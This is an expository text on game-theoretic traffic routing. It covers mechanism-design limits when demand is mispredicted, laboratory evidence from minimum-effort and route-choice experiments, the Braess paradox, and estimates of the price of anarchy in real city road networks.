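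No mechanism can both make every equilibrium optimal when the planner correctly predicts who will play and limit the damage when the prediction is wrong. Christodoulou and colleagues prove this for atomic games with a small example. Roads 1 and 2 each take k minutes when k players use them, and road 3 always takes 0.01 minutes. Player 1 chooses road 1 or road 2. Player 2 chooses road 2 or the combination of roads 1 and 3. The planner expects only these two players. At the optimum, player 1 uses road 1 and player 2 uses road 2, for a total of 2 minutes. It is also an equilibrium for player 1 to use road 2 and player 2 to use roads 1 and 3, for a total of 2.01 minutes.

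To remove the second equilibrium, the planner must make player 2 deviate from it. Raising the latency of road 1 or road 2 for a lone user would also slow the optimum, so the planner has to raise road 3's latency from 0.01 to at least 1 minute. If neither expected player turns up and a third player arrives who can use only road 3, that player's trip takes at least 100 times as long as necessary. This ratio can be made arbitrarily large by lowering road 3's original latency. A similar example rules out such a mechanism in non-atomic games.

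Christodoulou and colleagues also show that, in non-atomic games, a mechanism that has an optimal equilibrium when the prediction is exactly right cannot guarantee an equilibrium with a ratio below 4/3 once the prediction is even slightly wrong. Their example has two groups, each with half a unit of traffic and its own congestible road, whose latency equals its load. Every trip uses the group's own congestible road plus either a road that always takes 1 minute or the other group's congestible road. At the optimum, both groups use the constant roads, and the total latency is 3/2. To keep them there, the mechanism must raise each congestible road to at least 1 minute as soon as its load exceeds one half. If each group is slightly larger than predicted, both congestible roads exceed that load whatever routes the traffic takes, so every trip takes at least 2 minutes and the total is about 2.

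The example relies on two groups with different options. When all traffic has the same strategies, or travels through a network between several pairs of origins and destinations, the corresponding lower bound is 7/6. But if all traffic travels through a network from one origin to one destination, a mechanism can tolerate small errors. Christodoulou and colleagues leave spare room below the thresholds on the slowest route that the optimal flow uses. A modest amount of unexpected traffic can take that route without triggering added delay, so the ratio rises gradually from 1 instead of jumping.

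## Evidence from laboratory games and road networks

Two empirical questions are whether people settle where the potential is lowest and how much time they lose by doing so. Economists have studied the first mostly with a teamwork game that has several equilibria, one of which has the lowest potential. Route-choice experiments and traffic data bear more directly on the second.

### The minimum-effort game

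In the experiments of van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, each member of a group chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. When effort was costly, each player's earnings for the round, in dollars, were

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 earns $0.10. The best reply is always to match the lowest effort among the others, so there are seven equilibria, one for each common effort, and everyone earns more in those with higher effort.

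This is a congestion game in which the resources become cheaper with use. Treat each of the seven levels of effort as a resource, and let a player who chooses effort e use levels 1 to e. A level costs each user 10 cents, unless all n players use it, in which case each user gains 10 cents. Leaving out the fixed 60 cents, the potential and the total cost are

Φ = 0.10 × (sum of efforts) − 0.20 × (lowest effort),

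SC = 0.10 × (sum of efforts) − 0.20n × (lowest effort).

A higher minimum benefits all n players, but the potential counts that benefit only once. It therefore omits the benefit to others, just as it omits the harm to others on congested roads. If everyone chooses e, the potential is Φ = (0.10n − 0.20)e and the total cost is SC = −0.10ne. With more than two players, the potential is lowest when everyone chooses 1, the worst equilibrium for every player, while total cost is lowest when everyone chooses 7.

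The players were undergraduates at Texas A&M University. After each round they learned the lowest effort in their group and little else. Groups of 14 to 16 first played with costly effort. Some of them then played with free effort, again with costly effort, and finally in pairs (in one case a group of three). Crawford (1991) gives the outcomes in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*.

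| Players in a group | Cost of one unit of effort | Equilibrium with the lowest potential | What the players did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 | 10 cents | Everyone chooses 1 | 72% reached effort 1 within ten rounds |
| 14 to 16 | Free | Everyone chooses 7 | 96% reached effort 7 by the fifth round |
| 14 to 16 | 10 cents again | Everyone chooses 1 | 84% reached effort 1 within five rounds |
| 2, same partner throughout | 10 cents | All seven tie | 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds |
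| 2, new partner each round | 10 cents | All seven tie | No clear trend |

Monderer and Shapley noticed that the large groups with costly effort ended up at the equilibrium with the lowest potential, even though every player would have preferred any other equilibrium. They cautioned that this might be a coincidence.

There were good reasons for caution, because the collapse can be explained without a potential. A player who chooses 7 instead of 6 gains 10 cents if all the others choose 7 and loses 10 cents otherwise, so 7 is the better choice only if the probability that all the others choose it is at least 50 per cent. With 14 others who choose independently, each would have to choose 7 with a probability of about 95 per cent, while with one partner 50 per cent is enough. Crawford's similar explanation is that in a large group, a single player who drops to a lower effort makes that effort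 the best reply for everyone else, so players who adapt to what they have seen will drift downwards. The two-player games can't help to choose between these explanations and the potential, because the potential in those games is the same at all seven equilibria.

### Changing the cost of effort

Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, designed a sharper test. In their game a player earns the lowest effort minus c times their own effort. When all n players choose e, the potential is (nc − 1)e, so minimizing it selects the lowest effort if nc is above 1 and the highest if nc is below 1. Any c between 0 and 1 gives the same equilibria and the same best replies. If players only imitated others or chose the best reply to the previous round, changing c within this range would therefore make no difference. In the earlier experiments, nc had been 0 or at least 7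 in the large groups, and exactly 1 in the pairs.

Students at the University of Virginia played in pairs, with a new random partner in each of ten rounds, and could choose any effort from 110 to 170. The cost of effort was c = 1/4 in three sessions of ten students and c = 3/4 in three others. Efforts were similar at the start. Over the last three rounds they averaged 159 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost, and every low-cost session had a higher average than every high-cost session. If cost had no effect, the probability of a complete separation in that direction would be 1 in 20.

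The potential therefore predicted the direction correctly. It predicted the levels less well. Its minimisers are 170 and 110, but in two further sessions of twenty rounds the averages stopped moving towards these values after the sixth or seventh round. Goeree and Holt attribute the gap to random error of the kind assumed in logit dynamics. They fitted a single noise parameter to the data from the pairs and obtained predictions of 154 and 126. One high-cost session still ended at 112, after unusually low efforts in its first rounds. A prediction based only on payoffs cannot explain such differences between groups playing the same game.

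The same parameter was then used to predict behavior in new games with three players. With c = 1/10, efforts rose to the maximum and stayed there, while with c = 1/2 they fell, so three players coordinate well when c is low enough. Knez and Camerer had earlier suggested that coordination becomes much harder when a third player joins, but they used c = 1/2, for which a third player raises nc from 1 to 1.5.

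Goeree and Holt also ran a version in which earnings depend on the middle effort of three instead of the lowest. At c = 0.4, the potential selects a state in which two players choose 170 and one chooses 110. Strangers who meet for a single round have no way to agree on who should choose 110. About two thirds of their final choices were within 10 of either 110 or 170, and average effort was 136 in one session and 138 in the other. The average would have been 150 if every group had split this way.

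### Groups that did better than the potential predicts

Some groups reach high effort even where the potential selects low effort. Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023), in *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, describe an experiment by Berninghaus and Ehrhart with groups of eight. One group in six reached the highest effort over 10 rounds, three in six over 30, and five in six over 90. A longer game gives players more time to profit from a higher minimum effort, so it may be worth choosing high effort for a few rounds in the hope that others follow.

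Gärtner and colleagues could not reproduce this. They used 78 groups of four, compared with 18 groups in the original experiment, and varied the number of rounds separately from the money at stake in each. The highest common effort emerged in 3 of the 38 groups that played 10 rounds and in 4 of the 40 that played 50. Players started at about 5 on the effort scale from 1 to 7 and then drifted down. The larger experiment also differed from the original in other ways, including a lower return on effort, but it gives little reason to think that more rounds alone lead a group to high effort.

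The population may matter too. Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *Maximum effort in the minimum-effort game*, found that groups in Copenhagen often reached the best equilibrium, even with six members, and that the minimum was higher in groups with more Danes. Gärtner and colleagues, working in the same city, also found that Danish players started with higher efforts, but groups with more Danes did not coordinate better in the end.

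In *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection*, Chen and Chen deliberately made the prediction of low effort fail. They used Goeree and Holt's two-player game with c = 3/4, where efforts had fallen, but first gave the players a shared group identity. Players with a strong enough identity learned to choose high efforts when they met members of their own group. Chen and Chen explain this by assuming that a player gives weight α to the other player's earnings and 1 − α to their own. The game still has a potential, but the condition for low effort changes from nc > 1 to nc(1 − α) > 1. For two players with c = 3/4, α above 1/3 reverses the prediction.

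This keeps the potential as a description of what players jointly minimise, but makes the prediction harder to test because the money at stake no longer determines the potential. Unless researchers measure α separately, they can attribute any surprisingly good outcome to concern for others.

### Eighteen drivers and two hundred rounds

Coordination games test which equilibrium people choose, while route-choice games can test the more basic question of whether people end up at the equilibrium load or the optimal one. In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) had 18 students at the University of Bonn choose between a main road and a side road in each of 200 rounds. The main road took 6 + 2k minutes with k drivers, and the side road took 12 + 3k. The students knew that the main road was faster if both carried the same number of drivers, but not these formulas.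 Each round paid 40 points minus the travel time.

| Drivers on the side road | Time on the main road | Time on the side road | Potential Φ | Total latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 27 | 365 | 551 |
| 6 | 30 | 30 | 363 | 540 |
| 7 | 28 | 33 | 366 | 539 |

The potential is lowest when six drivers take the side road, and the assignments with this split are the only equilibria. Total latency is lowest with seven. In six sessions the students saw only their own travel time after each round, and the side road carried 5.98 drivers on average. In the other six they also saw the travel time on the road they had not taken, and the average was 6.06. All twelve session averages were between 5.85 and 6.17, clearly closer to the equilibrium of six than to the optimum of seven.

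Individual drivers kept switching roads, however. In a typical round, four or five of the 18 changed roads, and the number on the side road had a standard deviation between 1.5 and 1.9 across sessions. Switching declined in all six sessions where students saw both travel times, but the fluctuations lasted until the end of every session. One difficulty is that the equilibrium determines only how many drivers use each road. There are 18,564 ways to choose the six drivers for the side road, and no student had a reason to prefer one of them to another.

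Random choice does not explain the pattern either. If every student had chosen at random with the equilibrium probabilities, the side road would have carried 5.72 drivers on average and students would have switched roads 72 per cent more often. Selten and colleagues found that 44 per cent of the students tended to leave a road after a bad result, while 14 per cent tended to leave after a good one, perhaps because they expected a good road to attract a crowd. In every session, students who switched more often tended to earn less.

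These fluctuations add much more latency than moving from the optimum to the equilibrium, which adds one minute. With k drivers on the side road, total latency is 5k² − 66k + 756 minutes. If k varies around its average with standard deviation σ, the squared term adds an average of 5σ² minutes per round, which is between 12 and 19 minutes in these sessions. The price of anarchy of this game is about 1.002, but the students' total latency was roughly 3 per cent above the optimum. The worst-case bounds for equilibria do not cover losses from such fluctuations.

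### The Braess network

A game whose equilibrium is further from the optimum is a stronger test of whether people move towards an outcome that is bad for all of them. Experimenters usually use a network that Dietrich Braess described in 1968, in which adding a road can make every trip longer.

Suppose ten drivers travel from home to town by one of two routes. The northern route begins with a narrow road and ends with a wide one, and the southern route begins with a wide road and ends with a narrow one. A narrow road takes k minutes with k drivers, and a wide road always takes 11. In equilibrium five drivers use each route, and each trip takes 5 + 11 = 16 minutes. Now the town opens a shortcut, which takes no time, from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. A narrow road takes at most 10 minutes, so a driver always saves time by using the shortcut to avoid the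 wide roads. All ten drivers therefore use both narrow roads, and each trip takes 10 + 10 = 20 minutes.

The shortcut raises total latency at equilibrium from 160 to 200 minutes but lowers the potential from 140 to 110. A new road can never raise the lowest potential, because all the old states are still available, but it can raise the total latency of the state the drivers reach.

Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, tested two networks of this type with fairly large groups who chose routes repeatedly for money. After a shortcut was added, players converged with experience to the equilibrium routes, even though their earnings fell sharply. Gisches and Rapoport showed some players everyone's routes and payoffs after each round, and showed others only their own payoff. Overall route choices converged to equilibrium in both cases, so full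 information evidently did not enable players to avoid the shortcut together.

Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2009), in *Network architecture and traffic flows*, also found that a Braess shortcut lowered earnings. They compared it with the Pigou–Knight–Downs paradox, in which improving a road leaves equilibrium travel times unchanged. Suppose six units of divisible traffic use the two roads of the four-driver example. In equilibrium, 4.5 units are on road B, and every trip takes 9 minutes. If the town widens road B, cutting its travel time at load x from 2x to 1.5x minutes, trips on it are quicker until more traffic arrives from road A. In the new equilibrium, all six units use road B, and every trip again takes 9 minutes. In the experiment, players gained from such improvements at first and then lost the gains as traffic shifted.

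Total flows in Morgan and colleagues' experiment were close to equilibrium, with some systematic deviations that a simple model of reinforcement learning reproduced. So in these games, as in Selten's, the potential predicts average loads well. The players chose from a fixed set of routes and faced the same conditions repeatedly, which makes learning easier than it is for commuters. Commuters face changing weather and can also leave earlier, take a train or stay at home.

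### How the gap depends on demand

If traffic is divisible and the shortcut stays open, the equilibrium in the Braess network is close to optimal only when traffic is light or heavy. The two roads in the four-driver example show the same pattern.

| Units of traffic | Equilibrium trip (minutes) | Average trip at the optimum (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 8 | 16 | 14.4 | 1.11 |
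| 11 | 22 | 16.5 | 1.33 |
| 16 | 22 | 19 | 1.16 |
| 22 | 22 | 22 | 1 |

Up to 5.5 units of traffic, the narrow roads are so quick that everyone should use the shortcut, and everyone does. At 11 units the ratio reaches 4/3, the theoretical maximum for such latencies. Beyond 22 units the narrow roads are so slow that nobody wants to use both, and traffic divides equally between the two original routes, which is also the social optimum. The shortcut reduces travel times when there are fewer than about 7.3 units of traffic, increases them between 7.3 and 22 units, and has no effect above that.

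Youn, Gastner and Jeong (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, found a similar pattern on maps of real cities. They calculated equilibrium and optimal flows through Boston's road network from Harvard Square to Boston Common at many volumes of traffic. They made similar calculations for London (82 intersections and 217 road links) and New York (125 intersections and 319 streets). As *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand* (2019) summarises the results, the ratio in all three cities is 1 in light traffic, oscillates at intermediate volumes, and returns to 1 in heavy traffic.

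A ratio of 1 in heavy traffic means only that a planner could not reduce the delay by reassigning drivers; traffic may still be slow. The ratio does not always return to 1 as traffic grows. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) constructs networks of parallel roads between one origin and one destination in which the ratio keeps oscillating between two values above 1, however much traffic there is. These networks require unusual latencies, since polynomial latencies, as noted earlier, bring the ratio back to 1.

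The price of anarchy also depends on the mix of roads. *The price of anarchy is maximized at the percolation threshold* (2014) studies networks in which each link is randomly assigned to be either congestible or constant in latency. The ratio is highest when there are just enough congestible links to form a connected path across the network. An estimate for one city at one hour is therefore a poor guide to other cities, or to the same city at other hours.

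### Modelled equilibria and observed trips

The calculations for Boston, London and New York assume that drivers are at equilibrium, so they show how much time selfish routing would waste on those maps, but not whether drivers actually route themselves that way. They also use a single origin and destination, which leaves out most of the traffic that shares the streets. The Bonn experiment suggests how misleading the equilibrium assumption could be. An equilibrium model of that game would give a loss of 0.2 per cent, because it would leave out the daily switching that accounted for nearly all of the students' extra time.

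In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, a separate study with the same main title, Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016) use extensive traffic data from the roads of eastern Massachusetts to estimate how many people travel between each origin and destination and how drivers weigh their options. From the resulting model they estimate the price of anarchy and look for ways to reduce it. This replaces guesses about demand with data, but the estimate still depends on the assumption that drivers route themselves selfishly. If the drivers were making mistakes or following habits, these would be counted as preferences in the model.

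An estimate for Singapore puts the loss at between 11 and 22 per cent. It is based on trips that people actually made, so it includes the effects of their mistakes and habits. *When is selfish routing bad?* points out that the quantity behind this estimate can never be lower than the price of anarchy, so the true ratio should be smaller, and certainly below 4/3. How much smaller is hard to say, because nobody has observed a city at its social optimum. Even a study that records every trip has to use a model to estimate that optimum.
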